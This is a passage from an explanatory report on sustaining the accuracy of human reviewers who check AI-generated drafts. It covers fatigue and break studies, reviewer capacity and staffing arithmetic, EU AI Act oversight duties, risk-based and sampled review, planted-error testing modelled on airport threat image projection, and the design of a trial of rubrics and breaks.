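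Evidence from exam scoring is more hopeful, but it concerns longer rests and shorter days. Trained raters score recorded answers in the speaking part of TOEFL, a test of English for people who want to study abroad. *A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared 72 of these raters under four schedules that differed in shift length and session length. The raters scored about 14,000 recordings. Of these, 5,446 already had an agreed correct score, so the researchers could measure accuracy directly.

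Raters with shorter shifts or shorter sessions were more accurate on average, more consistent and more productive. A six-hour shift of three two-hour sessions gave the best accuracy and consistency. Accuracy was high overall, so raters on the other schedules also did acceptable work.

This is the most relevant experiment on schedules for a company that pays people to score chatbot answers. The raters scored one answer after another on a scale, and the researchers could compare many of those scores with a set standard. The experiment is less relevant to a doctor checking letters, who has to find a particular wrong detail rather than just give a score.

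The schedule with two-hour sessions was the best of those tested, but this does not show that two hours is the best session length. The European limit for baggage screeners is 20 minutes. The schedule also combined shorter sessions with a shorter working day. A manager who splits a long shift into two-hour sessions but keeps the same total hours may get less than half of the benefit if the length of the day matters most.

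Long gaps between sessions can make reviewers less accurate. Finn, Wendler and colleagues (2018), in *Does the Time Between Scoring Sessions Impact Scoring Accuracy?*, studied people who score essays for the GRE, an entrance exam for postgraduate courses. The more days raters had gone without scoring, the less accurate they were when they came back. After several days, people can forget where the line between two scores lies. A ten-minute break is unlikely to have that effect, but someone who reviews AI output only every other week might need a few worked examples before starting.

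### Breaks in online piecework

Many people who rate AI output work from home and are paid per item. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested short diversions in that kind of work in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*. They recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave them at least an hour's worth of one of three jobs: rating Wikipedia articles, deciding whether two database entries referred to the same thing, or identifying the subject of an image. The queue included items with known answers.

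In each job, 30 workers had no diversions, 30 occasionally got a comic to read, and 30 got a game in which they could gamble some of their earnings at fair odds. The researchers adjusted the pay so that nobody lost money by taking a break.

The diversions affected how long people stayed more than how well they worked. The paper's regression results imply that workers rated about three times as many Wikipedia articles with the game and four to five times as many with the comic. In the database job, only the comic kept people working longer. In the image job, people left sooner with the game and did less than half as much. Accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

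The researchers suspect that a diversion works best when it resembles the job. Reading a comic is fairly similar to reading an article, while a game disrupts someone who is sorting images every few seconds. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people need a change from monotony, but it fits with the way switching between tasks impairs performance.

If breaks keep bored workers from quitting, the later answers will include many from people who would otherwise have left. Average accuracy could then stay the same even if the breaks helped each person, because the group with breaks would contain more tired people. A study could test for this by giving each person a fixed number of items. For a review team, a diversion that keeps raters working for an extra hour could add many late, careless judgments to a dataset.

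People in the comparison group may also have paused on their own. People who do paid tasks at home often look at something else for a few seconds, and a scheduled diversion adds less for someone who is already checking their phone.

### Feeling better and judging better

The fatigue and vigour results that Albulescu and colleagues pooled all came from questionnaires. People know whether they have had a break, and most expect it to refresh them, so they could report less fatigue and more vigour even if nothing else had changed. The blink measurements from breast screening suggest the difference is partly physical. But even a real reduction in fatigue improves accuracy only if fatigue caused the errors.

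Rest does not correct excessive trust in the AI, and it may not undo a shift in the criterion either. The face-matching students and the screeners both changed their criterion as they worked, and breaks did not reverse the change in either group.

*Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) compared four kinds of break, including a video, a plain reminder to rest and an interactive story told through a wearable augmented-reality device. Participants rated the quality of their own work after the break on a seven-point scale, and the ratings averaged 5.56 with the story, 4.56 with the video and 4.00 with the reminder. The study did not count errors, so these ratings don't show that the work was better. People who have just enjoyed a break may well rate whatever they do next more highly.

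People can continue to feel better for some time after a break. *Individual Determinants of Rest-Break Behavior in Occupational Settings* describes a study in which office workers felt less tired for the hour after a break they had chosen to take, and another in which students felt better for at least 20 minutes after a pause in a lecture. That is a good reason to offer breaks, whatever their effect on accuracy. Reviewing is dull work, and Buser suggests that distress might affect performance in the long run, which a one-hour experiment can't detect.

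If a manager introduces breaks and then surveys the team, reviewers will probably say they are less tired, but they could still be missing as many errors as before.

### Length, timing, activity and choice

The evidence on break length is mixed. Across the studies in the 2022 meta-analysis, longer breaks were associated with better performance, but those studies differed in many other ways. Chavaillaz and Sauer varied break length within a single task and found that ten-minute breaks did no better than five-minute ones. Wendsche and colleagues also found no clear link between break length and the amount of work people did.

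The best timing for breaks is also unsettled. According to the theory of strain, breaks should be early and frequent, yet Wendsche and colleagues found that neither the number of breaks nor the interval between them made a significant difference. In the review of surgeons' breaks, longer intervals between breaks tended to bring more benefit. With so few studies, these comparisons could easily miss a real effect. Letting a reviewer finish the current draft seems safer than having a timer lock the screen partway through, though no experiment here tested that.

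There is slightly more evidence on what people should do during a break. Albulescu and colleagues cite research that linked work-related activities during breaks with worse mood and sleep, and stretching or exercise with less fatigue. In *Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks*, people who watched videos said their eyes felt more tired. For someone who reads all day, taking a walk is therefore a more promising break than looking at a phone or an inbox, at least for comfort. The students who read magazines between sets of faces were not resting their eyes either, and might have done better with a different activity.

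Letting people choose their own breaks did no harm in the student experiment, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues favour it for breast screeners, along with fewer interruptions from other people. Reviewers who choose their own breaks don't have to stop when the work is going well. But surveys of voluntary breaks can be misleading because people tend to take them when they are already tired, so those who pause often may look the most exhausted even if the pauses are helping.

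Letting reviewers choose when to take breaks also relies on them noticing when they need to stop. The sailors who searched sonar scans through the night became worse at telling when they were right, and a reviewer who is speeding up may feel efficient and see no reason to rest. Raters paid per item also lose money whenever they pause, so many will keep going unless the employer pays for the time, as in the Mechanical Turk experiment.

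## How many outputs one person can properly review

Breaks, rubrics and careful checking all take time. If a team has more drafts than it can properly review in a day, even well-rested reviewers will have to skip some or hurry through them all.

### The capacity condition

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses this limit as a condition that must hold if people are to review outputs properly:

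V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a given period, whereas in Lijo's formula V is the checking time. L is the number of minutes a reviewer needs to check one output as thoroughly as the organisation requires. C is the number of minutes reviewers have available. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis because nobody has measured these quantities across real organisations.

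L is the hardest of the three to determine. Naito divides it into working out what kind of statement a passage makes, judging it by the right standard, and acting on the result. For example, a factual report has to be true, while an inference only has to be plausible. Naito argues that a more accurate AI system won't reduce the time spent acting on outputs, because people have to act on sound ones too. That seems less true of clinic letters, where much of the reviewer's work is correcting mistakes.

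Counting outputs can also hide large differences in L. A patent application with three claims and ten pages takes far less work than one with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty cited references.

When V × L is greater than C, the team has only a fraction of the time it needs. Naito calls this fraction, C ÷ (V × L), the coverage ratio.

### A staffing example

Suppose a team receives 600 AI drafts a day and each takes four minutes to check, for a total of 2,400 minutes. A reviewer who works three two-hour periods and spends an hour of that time on short breaks has 300 minutes for checking, so the team needs eight reviewers. All figures in this example are illustrative.

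With only five reviewers, the team has 1,500 minutes and a coverage ratio of 0.625. The reviewers could spend 2.5 minutes on every draft, or they could spend the full four minutes on 375 drafts and send out the other 225 unread. The table compares the two choices using the detection formula from Lijo's model. It assumes a reviewer takes two minutes on average to find a defect and 30 of the 600 drafts contain one.

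| Arrangement | Minutes per checked draft | Share of defects caught in checked drafts | Defects that escape (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers check every draft | 4 | 86% | 4 |
| Five reviewers check every draft | 2.5 | 71% | 9 |
| Five reviewers check 375 drafts chosen at random | 4 | 86% | 14 |

Under the formula's assumption that the first minutes of checking find the most errors, hurrying lets fewer errors through than skipping drafts. That assumption may not hold for every job. If a reviewer needs two minutes to open the right spreadsheet, a 2.5-minute check will find very little.

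The smaller team would also report fewer errors, about 21 a day instead of 26. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which don't include the ones reviewers miss, so a manager could see the lower count and conclude that the AI had improved.

Eight reviewers are only just enough. If one is ill, the other seven have 3.5 minutes per draft and catch about 83% of defects. Eight are too few if half of the drafts arrive within two hours and must go out straight away, because those drafts need 1,200 minutes of checking and eight people have only 960, even without breaks. Baggage screeners became less accurate over a session only when they were busy, so a team large enough for the average day may still do badly at peak times.

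Hiring is also a temporary solution if the workload keeps growing. Naito calculates that if the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps much more, so Naito proposes capping the amount of work admitted to review, measured by easily counted features such as pages and claims.

The argument applies to institutions that accept work from anyone, such as patent offices, courts and academic journals. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's total, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. A hospital's letters, by contrast, increase only as fast as its consultations, so it may be able to hire enough people to check them. An organisation that runs its own AI system can generate fewer drafts.

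### What patent examiners do with less time

Strong evidence on shortened reviews comes from the US patent office, where examiners search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. Examiners must grant an application unless they can give a reason to refuse it, so approval is the default, as it often is for an AI draft.

The office expects examiners to work faster as they rise through the pay grades. Each promotion cuts the time allowed for an application by roughly 10% to 15%. For an invention in artificial intelligence, an examiner has 45.1 hours at grade 7 and 23.4 at grade 14. For a simple type of tool, the figures are 19.7 and 10.2 hours.

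*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses these promotions to study how review time affected 1.4 million applications. It compares each examiner's work at different grades, so the results don't simply reflect more lenient examiners being promoted.

Patent examiners granted a larger share of applications when they had less time to review each one. By grade 14, when they had about half as long as at grade 7, their grant rate was 9 to 19 percentage points higher, depending on the statistical model. The overall grant rate was 68%. With less time, examiners also supplied a smaller share of the prior art cited in the patents they granted, which suggests that they searched less. A smaller share of their rejections were for obviousness, which takes especially long to demonstrate because the examiner has to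 piece together several earlier sources. Owners were less likely to renew patents granted by examiners at the higher grades, a sign that the extra patents were less valuable.

Growing experience is unlikely to explain the higher grant rate, which jumped after promotions but fell as examiners spent more years at the same grade. Lighter supervision is harder to rule out, because the last two promotions let examiners sign off more decisions alone, and supervisors may have informally relaxed their oversight before that. However, the grant rate also rose after earlier promotions that brought no formal change in supervision. Frakes and Wasserman add that shirking alone wouldn't obviously explain why examiners cut back most on the slowest kind of rejection.

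The study had no list of which patents were valid, so it could not count mistakes directly. Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review new research, describes later work in which Frakes and Wasserman used subsequent legal challenges, among other evidence. They found that rushed examiners were more likely to grant an invalid patent than to refuse a valid one. They estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in the costs of patent applications and lawsuits.

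These examiners had hours for each application and weren't checking AI output, so the size of the effect may be very different for someone with 2.5 minutes per draft. But the pattern is worrying for any job where approval is the default, because people who search less have less evidence for refusing, and asking them to be stricter would not supply it.

### Legal limits on review work

Two older review jobs have legal limits, one on continuous time and the other on items per day. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), airport screeners should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least ten minutes away from them. The rule applies only when the flow of images is uninterrupted.

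An airport security expert told Buser and colleagues that the 20-minute limit for baggage screeners was probably based on laboratory studies of vigilance, where performance often declines after about 15 minutes. The researchers say the limit did not come from research on baggage screening itself. After their own airport study, they suggested considering a limit of 30 or 40 minutes. The 20-minute rule is therefore a precaution, and its exact length is weak evidence about when someone checking AI drafts should stop.

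In the United States, laboratory staff who check cervical and other samples for abnormal cells may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over no less than eight working hours. In an eight-hour day, that allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposes a stricter limit of 80 gynaecological slides in revisions to the state's standards, which would raise the average to six minutes.

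The figure of 100 is an upper limit, not a target. Each laboratory must set a personal limit for every member of staff, based on that person's accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. These personal limits are a better model for AI review than the figure of 100 because they are based on measured performance. Baggage screeners' performance also varied far more from person to person than over a session, so a single quota could be too high for some reviewers and needlessly low for others.

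Technology can make a fixed limit out of date. ASCT (2012), a professional body for these laboratory staff, noted in a public comment that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration set limits of 200 slides a day for one machine that helps staff read slides and 170 for another. A limit for AI review would have the same problem, because a better screen or longer drafts could change how long each check takes.

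### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include certain systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. An AI tool that drafts sales briefs would not normally count as high-risk.

Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

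The European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes amendments up to July 2026, does not limit working hours, require breaks or cap the number of outputs per person. Its closest equivalent to a staffing rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. This rule roughly doubles the reviewer time needed for each output.

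Organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. "Support" could reasonably include enough time to do the work, but the article doesn't define it that way. It also lets organisations decide how to use their own staff and resources, as activeMind.legal's *Article 26* shows.

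None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that governance rules in general describe what overseers must do but contain little about whether they realistically can do it. An organisation could give its reviewers good training and an effective stop button, yet still send each of them twice as many drafts as they have time to read. Article 14 sets no numerical limit on reviewers' workload, so the organisation has to work out V, L and C for itself.

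### Rotating reviewers

Rotation means moving people between reviewing and other work. Airports use it to comply with the 20-minute rule. Buser explains that screeners can spend the next ten minutes searching bags by hand or helping passengers prepare their luggage, so the airport doesn't lose that time altogether. But screeners who work in a room away from the checkpoint lose some time walking back and forth.

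Rotation keeps sessions short but leaves less time for checking. If reviewers in the staffing example followed the airport pattern, each would have 240 minutes a day instead of 300, and the team would need ten people instead of eight. A team of five would have two minutes per draft and catch 63% of defects, compared with 71% under the original schedule. To get back to 71%, rotation would have to cut the average time they need to find a defect from 2 minutes to 1.6.

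It is unclear whether rotating reviewers between tasks would keep their reviews accurate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotation to protect reviewers' attention, but their position paper doesn't test it in an experiment. The face-matching study is a poor test because the students who changed rooms went straight back to the same task. With enough staff, every draft still gets read under rotation, but rotation doesn't address faults that reviewers miss because they trust the AI or can't see the source.

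### Reviewing by risk

A team can also spend more time on the drafts most likely to contain a serious error. Suppose 200 of the 600 drafts contain 24 of the 30 defects, perhaps because those drafts involve medication changes. Five reviewers could spend five minutes on each of these and 1.25 minutes on each of the others. By the same formula, they would miss about five defects, which is close to the result with eight reviewers. They would miss nine if they spent 2.5 minutes on every draft.

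The gain depends on sorting the drafts correctly. If the sorting were no better than chance, the same schedule would let 11 or 12 defects through, which is worse than treating every draft alike. Sorting only by the likelihood of an error can also miss drafts in which errors are rare but very harmful, so the team has to consider harm as well.

Most of the remaining errors would be in the low-risk drafts, where reviewers in this example would catch fewer than half of the defects. Low-risk work still carries some risk; in the German breast-screening study, radiologists found a few cancers in examinations that the software had judged normal. If a team stops reading its low-risk drafts entirely, it can't notice when they become riskier, for example after an update to the AI system.

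### Checking a sample

In the staffing example, reading a random tenth of the drafts would take 240 minutes a day, which is less than one reviewer's time. But the other 540 drafts would go out unread, with about 27 defects among them. Sampling is therefore a poor substitute for reviewing every draft when a single error could hurt someone.

Sampling is more useful for learning how often the AI system goes wrong than for catching individual errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study many outputs over days or weeks and improve the system. Sampling belongs to systemic oversight. It may be enough on its own for work that people can easily correct later, such as tags on an internal archive.

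A random sample of drafts gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Over 20 working days, reviewers would read 1,200 drafts containing about 60 defects and find about 52 of them. They would estimate an error rate of 4.3%, give or take about 1.2 percentage points, when the true rate was 5%. The estimate would usually be a little low because reviewers miss some errors in the drafts they read. The sample would also probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 drafts.

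In US laboratories, staff examine every slide, and a supervisor also reviews a 10% sample of the cases they judged negative. This second review helps set each person's workload limit.

### Running automatic checks first

Software can take over checks with a definite answer, such as whether a number in a sales brief matches the spreadsheet. If this cut the reviewer's time per draft from four minutes to three, the team in the example would need six people instead of eight.

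Even with the software, the reviewer would still have to judge whether a correct number supported the sentence around it. A dose check also would not have caught the false reason for the metformin increase. If the software compares a number with the wrong cell, both it and the reviewer may miss the error, because reviewers are less likely to look up a number that has passed.

Removing the easy errors also makes errors rarer in the remaining drafts. If the software caught 20 of the 30 defective drafts and set them aside, only 1.7% of the rest would be defective, down from 5%. Reviewers would receive fewer defective drafts, but the prevalence effect could make them miss a larger share of them. They should therefore spend some of the time saved checking for faults the software can't detect, not just reviewing more drafts.

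A second AI system can check less clear-cut qualities, such as whether a summary is fair. Naito objects that someone then has to check that system, and that a person who approves work based only on its assessment is certifying something nobody has reviewed. Testing the second system on drafts with known errors partly answers this objection, because the team can learn which errors it usually misses. But the two systems may miss the same errors, and a test can include only the kinds of error that someone thought of.

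These methods work better together. A team of five could use software to check the figures, spend most of its time on high-risk drafts and review a random sample of the low-risk ones for a full four minutes each. If the sample turned up more errors than expected, the team would know that it had sorted the drafts wrongly or needed more reviewers.

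## How to tell whether a team's reviews are getting worse

Managers can easily see how many drafts reviewers approve and how long each review takes, but neither figure shows whether the reviews are accurate. If approvals rise and review times fall, the AI system may have improved, the latest batch may have been easy, or the reviewers may have stopped checking carefully. The table gives invented figures for 1,000 drafts.

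| | Defective drafts | Defects caught | Sound drafts wrongly flagged | Drafts approved | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 80 | 45 | 875 | 20 |
| Better AI system | 40 | 32 | 48 | 920 | 8 |
| Easier batch | 50 | 45 | 35 | 920 | 5 |
| Careless reviewers | 100 | 50 | 30 | 920 | 50 |

The approval rate rises from 87.5% to 92% in all three cases. Careless reviewers let through more than twice as many errors as before, but fewer errors get through with the better AI system or the easier batch.

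Tracking review times isn't enough to tell whether a team's reviews are getting worse. Screeners in the 18-week airport study sped up whether they were busy or not, but the share of planted threats they caught clearly fell only when they were busy.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have the most developed system of planted errors, called threat image projection. It puts a fictional threat in the images of about 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspicious item, the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again with the threat removed. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag.

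Airports often calculate each screener's hit rate every six months. EU rules require extra training for those who fall below a set rate, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their results.

In the 18-week study by Buser and colleagues, the screeners who could work for up to an hour at a time judged an average of 13,073 images each. Of these, 287 (2.2%) contained a planted threat, or only about five per session. You can therefore learn almost nothing about a screener from one bad session, because those five images might have been difficult.

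Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, worked out how many planted threats it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They analysed about 1.2 million shown to 728 screeners over four years at a European airport. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences between them rather than chance. To estimate it, they repeatedly split each screener's planted threats into two random halves and checked how well the hit rate in one half predicted the hit rate in the other.

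Reliability rose with the number of plants as a standard formula predicts. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has this reliability:

k × r ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × r]

In the first half-year, 93 plants gave a reliability of 0.7. Four times as many would give 2.8 ÷ 3.1, or about 0.9.

| Reliability | Plants needed, first half-year | Plants needed, last half-year | Screeners with too few in the last half-year |
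|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 53% |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 82% |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 100% |

A reliability of 0.7 is usually enough for comparing groups or getting a first impression. For decisions that affect someone's job, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8. By the last half-year, most screeners had seen too few planted items to reach either level.

The number of planted pictures needed grew because the average hit rate rose over the four years, perhaps because screeners improved or because they came to recognise the pictures. When nearly all screeners catch almost every planted picture, their scores no longer separate the best from the rest. The researchers suggest replacing easy pictures once the average hit rate approaches 90%.

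They also compared the scores with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted threats also caught more real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the planted threats. A score on planted errors can therefore show which reviewers are doing better or whether a team is changing, but it probably overstates the share of real errors that reviewers catch.

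### How planted errors mislead

Some planted items are easy to recognise as fakes. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images from an airport. The screeners saw flaws in 24% of them, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged the situation unrealistic in 26%, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems.

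A planted error can look genuine and still be far easier to catch than the errors that matter. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers had 83 other screeners search these images. Threats that lay at an odd angle to everything else were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed threats only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Leaving out the simplest, least cluttered bags lowered the detection rate by much more, about 10 percentage points.

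A dose of 50,000 mg planted in a clinic letter would be too obvious to be a useful test. Real mistakes that reviewers caught in earlier drafts are probably a better source of planted errors, since software can insert them into similar letters. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong facts, or the team will learn only how well reviewers catch the errors that are easiest to insert.

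A team also can't calculate a false alarm rate from planted errors alone. The ordinary bags in the four-year airport study couldn't provide one either, because many of the rejected bags did break a rule, for example by containing too much liquid. A team can solve this by also planting drafts that experts have checked and found sound. It can then calculate d' and c as well as the hit rate.

Some airport systems show a complete, prepared image of a bag instead of adding a threat to a real one. Staff can remove unrealistic images in advance and include harmless bags, but the method works only if the screener can't see the actual bag. Similarly, a company can give paid raters prepared chatbot answers, but a doctor would notice a letter about a patient they had never met. To test the doctor, software would have to alter a real letter, then restore the correct text before anyone could send it,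 whether or not the doctor had spotted the change.

Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 1% of a team's drafts are defective and the manager plants errors in another 2%, reviewers see about three times as many errors as before, and they may catch a larger share of them than they would without the test. The planting rate should stay the same from month to month, because otherwise the manager may mistake the effect of a new rate for a change in the reviewers.

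The feedback can also mislead screeners who have only ever seen fictional threats, because they may assume that a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no fictional threat. Buser and colleagues give this as one reason to continue covert tests.

Reviewers may also resent secret tests, especially if their pay depends on the results. They might hunt for planted errors instead of reading normally, warn each other about them, or flag anything doubtful to protect themselves. The airport studies didn't measure such distrust, but the reliability figures suggest that reviewers would have good reason to object if a manager judged them on a few dozen planted errors. It seems fairer to tell reviewers that the queue contains planted errors, but not which ones they are, and to use the results to assess the team as a whole.

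### Planted errors in AI ratings

The airport results come from images, but a recent experiment used planted errors to test people checking an AI system's judgments. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) describes an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on points such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 videos on ten points each. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores.

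The researchers had planted errors in 34 of the 120 AI scores by changing each by at least two points. They later discarded eight of these errors, nearly a quarter, because the experts had no clear consensus or the error couldn't be verified from the video alone. This is a good reason to have someone check planted errors before a test begins.

Experts caught 44% of the remaining errors, meaning they rated their agreement with the AI's score 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 29% of errors that were two points out, 41% of those three points out and 55% of those four points out. They also rejected 10% of the AI's sound scores. The 44% and 10% rates imply a d' of about 1.1 and a c of about 0.7, so the experts leaned towards accepting the AI's scores.

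A team can get almost any hit rate it likes by planting larger or smaller errors. If January's planted errors are off by a factor of ten and February's by 20%, the hit rate will probably fall even if the reviewers are just as careful. Each period therefore needs the same mix of easy and hard errors.

The experts changed only 21% of their own scores where the AI's score contained a planted error and 17% where it was sound. This isn't necessarily a failure, because they had scored each video before seeing the AI's output, and someone who thinks the AI is wrong has good reason to keep their original score. But a team that counted only changes would have missed much of what the experts noticed, so it should record what reviewers think of the AI's output as well as any changes they make.

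The experiment doesn't show how well people would do in ordinary review, because more than a quarter of the AI's scores contained a planted change and the experts had already formed their own view of every video. It also didn't compare early and late performance, so it gives no evidence about fatigue.

### Blind second review

In a blind second review, another person checks the same draft without seeing the first reviewer's decision. Its advantage over planting errors is that it tests reviewers on real ones. Schools Week's *Inside the exams factory* describes a similar practice at exam boards, where two examiners mark the same work independently.

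Suppose one reviewer finds 40 errors in a batch, a second finds 35, and 28 of those errors were found by both. An expert confirms that all the errors are real. The first reviewer found 28 of the second reviewer's 35 errors, which suggests a hit rate of 80%. If that rate applied to the whole batch, there would be 50 errors in total (40 ÷ 0.8). The two reviewers found 47 between them, so there would be three that neither found.

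This calculation assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than usual for the other to find. That is rarely true, because some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone. If both reviewers had missed the same 23 errors instead of three, the first reviewer's true hit rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%.

In an extreme example from the EduPanel study, a video on cell division placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it on their own. A second human opinion would not have revealed the mistake, but the AI flagged it.

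A second review can also hide a decline if both reviewers are tired. If the second reviewer checks the drafts in the same order at the same time of day, both may miss more errors towards the end and still agree. A fresh reviewer who receives early and late drafts in random order gives a better comparison, but this takes so much time that most teams could do it only for a sample.

### Items with known scores

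People who score outputs, such as paid raters of chatbot answers, need a slightly different test because they can score too generously or too harshly. Exam boards in England use pre-marked answers called seeds. According to *How GCSE and A Level marking works*, senior examiners select some students' answers, agree on a mark for each, and mix them at random into the normal marking.

Ofqual's *Exam marking* (2018) explains what happens when an examiner's mark is too far from the agreed one. The examiner has to stop marking that question while a team leader reviews their work and gives feedback, but can continue with other questions. After repeated failures, someone else may take over the question permanently. It would also be sensible to let a rater who scores accuracy well but tone badly keep scoring accuracy.

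Seeds measure how closely a marker's scores match those of the senior examiners, which, as *Which is better* notes, assumes that the senior examiners are right. When a chatbot answers an ambiguous question, the agreed score may only be the opinion of whoever wrote the test, and a rater who disagrees could be the better judge.

Known scores can also reveal rater drift, a gradual change in how strictly people score. *Marking consistency metrics* used them to track exam marking and found that its consistency was fairly stable between 2013 and 2017. Another way to look for drift is to have current raters rescore some old answers and compare the results with the original scores.

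That comparison can go badly wrong, as Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, demonstrate. In their artificial example, every answer scores 1 or 2, and half of the answers get the other score the second time, whatever they scored at first. If a manager selects 50 answers of each kind, the average stays the same. If 90 of the 100 selected answers originally scored 2, then 45 of them drop to 1 while only five rise to 2. The average falls by 0.4, and the raters seem to have become stricter. If 80 originally scored 1, the average rises by 0.3, and they seem more lenient. (The row and column labels in the printed table appear to be swapped, since its caption fits only this reading.)

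A manager who rescores mostly answers that once got top marks could easily mistake a normal fall in scores for a change in the team's reviewing. Some of those marks were too high by chance, so the average will tend to fall even if the reviewers haven't changed. The manager can avoid this mistake by having two people score the same answers at the start, and by looking at later changes separately for each original score. If the second person, scoring on the same day, marked down a quarter of the answers that the first person gave top marks, a similar drop six months later isn't a sign of drift.

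### How many planted errors it takes

Suppose a team wants to know whether its hit rate falls from 90% early in a session to 80% late in it. The number of planted errors needed in each period is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two hit rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a change when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a fall from 90% to 80%, the result is 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or 196 planted errors in each period. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would take about 680 in each period.

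Five plants per session, spread over three periods, average fewer than two per period. One reviewer would need about 118 sessions to reach 196 per period. At the pace of the airport screeners in the longer sessions, that would take about eight months, and by then the AI system and the reviewer's experience would probably both have changed. A team of 20 could collect the same number in six sessions each. Pooled results can show fairly quickly whether the team's reviews get worse over a session, but not which members' reviews do.

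The formula treats every planted error as an independent test, which isn't true when one person judges many of them. How this changes the number of planted errors needed depends on the comparison. If a team compares two different groups of reviewers, each reviewer judges 20 planted errors, and 5% of the variation in results comes from lasting differences between people, the team must multiply the number by 1 + (19 × 0.05), or 1.95. That raises it from 196 per group to about 380.

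Comparing the same people early and late avoids most of this problem, because a skilled reviewer raises the hit rate in both periods. With the same 5%, the team would need slightly fewer plants than the formula gives, as long as everyone declines by a similar amount. If some people decline sharply and others not at all, the team needs more reviewers, and giving the same few people more plants won't be enough.

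### A trial of rubrics and breaks

A team with enough reviewers can use planted errors to test rubrics and breaks together. Suppose 40 paid raters check short chatbot answers at one a minute. Half, chosen at random, use a rubric throughout. Every rater works five two-hour sessions with breaks and five without, in random order. The rubric has to stay with the same people because they can't forget its contents for the next session, but they can easily switch between break schedules.

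| | Sessions with breaks | Sessions without breaks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 raters with the rubric | 100 | 100 |
| 20 raters without the rubric | 100 | 100 |

Each session has three 40-minute reviewing periods. On days with breaks, raters rest for ten minutes after the first and second periods. The breaks lengthen the session instead of reducing the reviewing time, so everyone judges 120 answers at the same pace. Everyone also receives the same short list of error types.

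Every period contains two planted errors and four answers that experts have confirmed as sound, all in random positions. Each rater judges 60 planted errors over the ten sessions and should never see the same one twice. If as many are unusable as in the EduPanel study, the team should prepare about 80. Across the raters, each error should appear equally often in the first, second and third periods.

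Raters know that the trial includes planted errors but don't learn their results until it is over, because feedback along the way could change how they work. The results don't affect their pay. Someone outside the trial also does a blind second review of a random sample of the ordinary answers. If a remedy helps raters catch a larger share of the planted errors but not of the real ones, the planted errors were probably unrealistic.

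The main measure, which the team chooses in advance, is the change in hit rate from the first period to the third. The team also compares d' and c between the periods.

Testing the rubric and breaks together lets all 400 sessions count towards both comparisons. Each period has 400 planted errors with the rubric and 400 without. If the hit rate fell from 90% to 80% without the rubric but stayed at 90% with it, the team would need about 340 planted errors per period in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same figures apply to breaks. Finding out whether breaks help more when raters also have a rubric would take more than 600 planted errors per period in each of the four groups, and this trial has 200.
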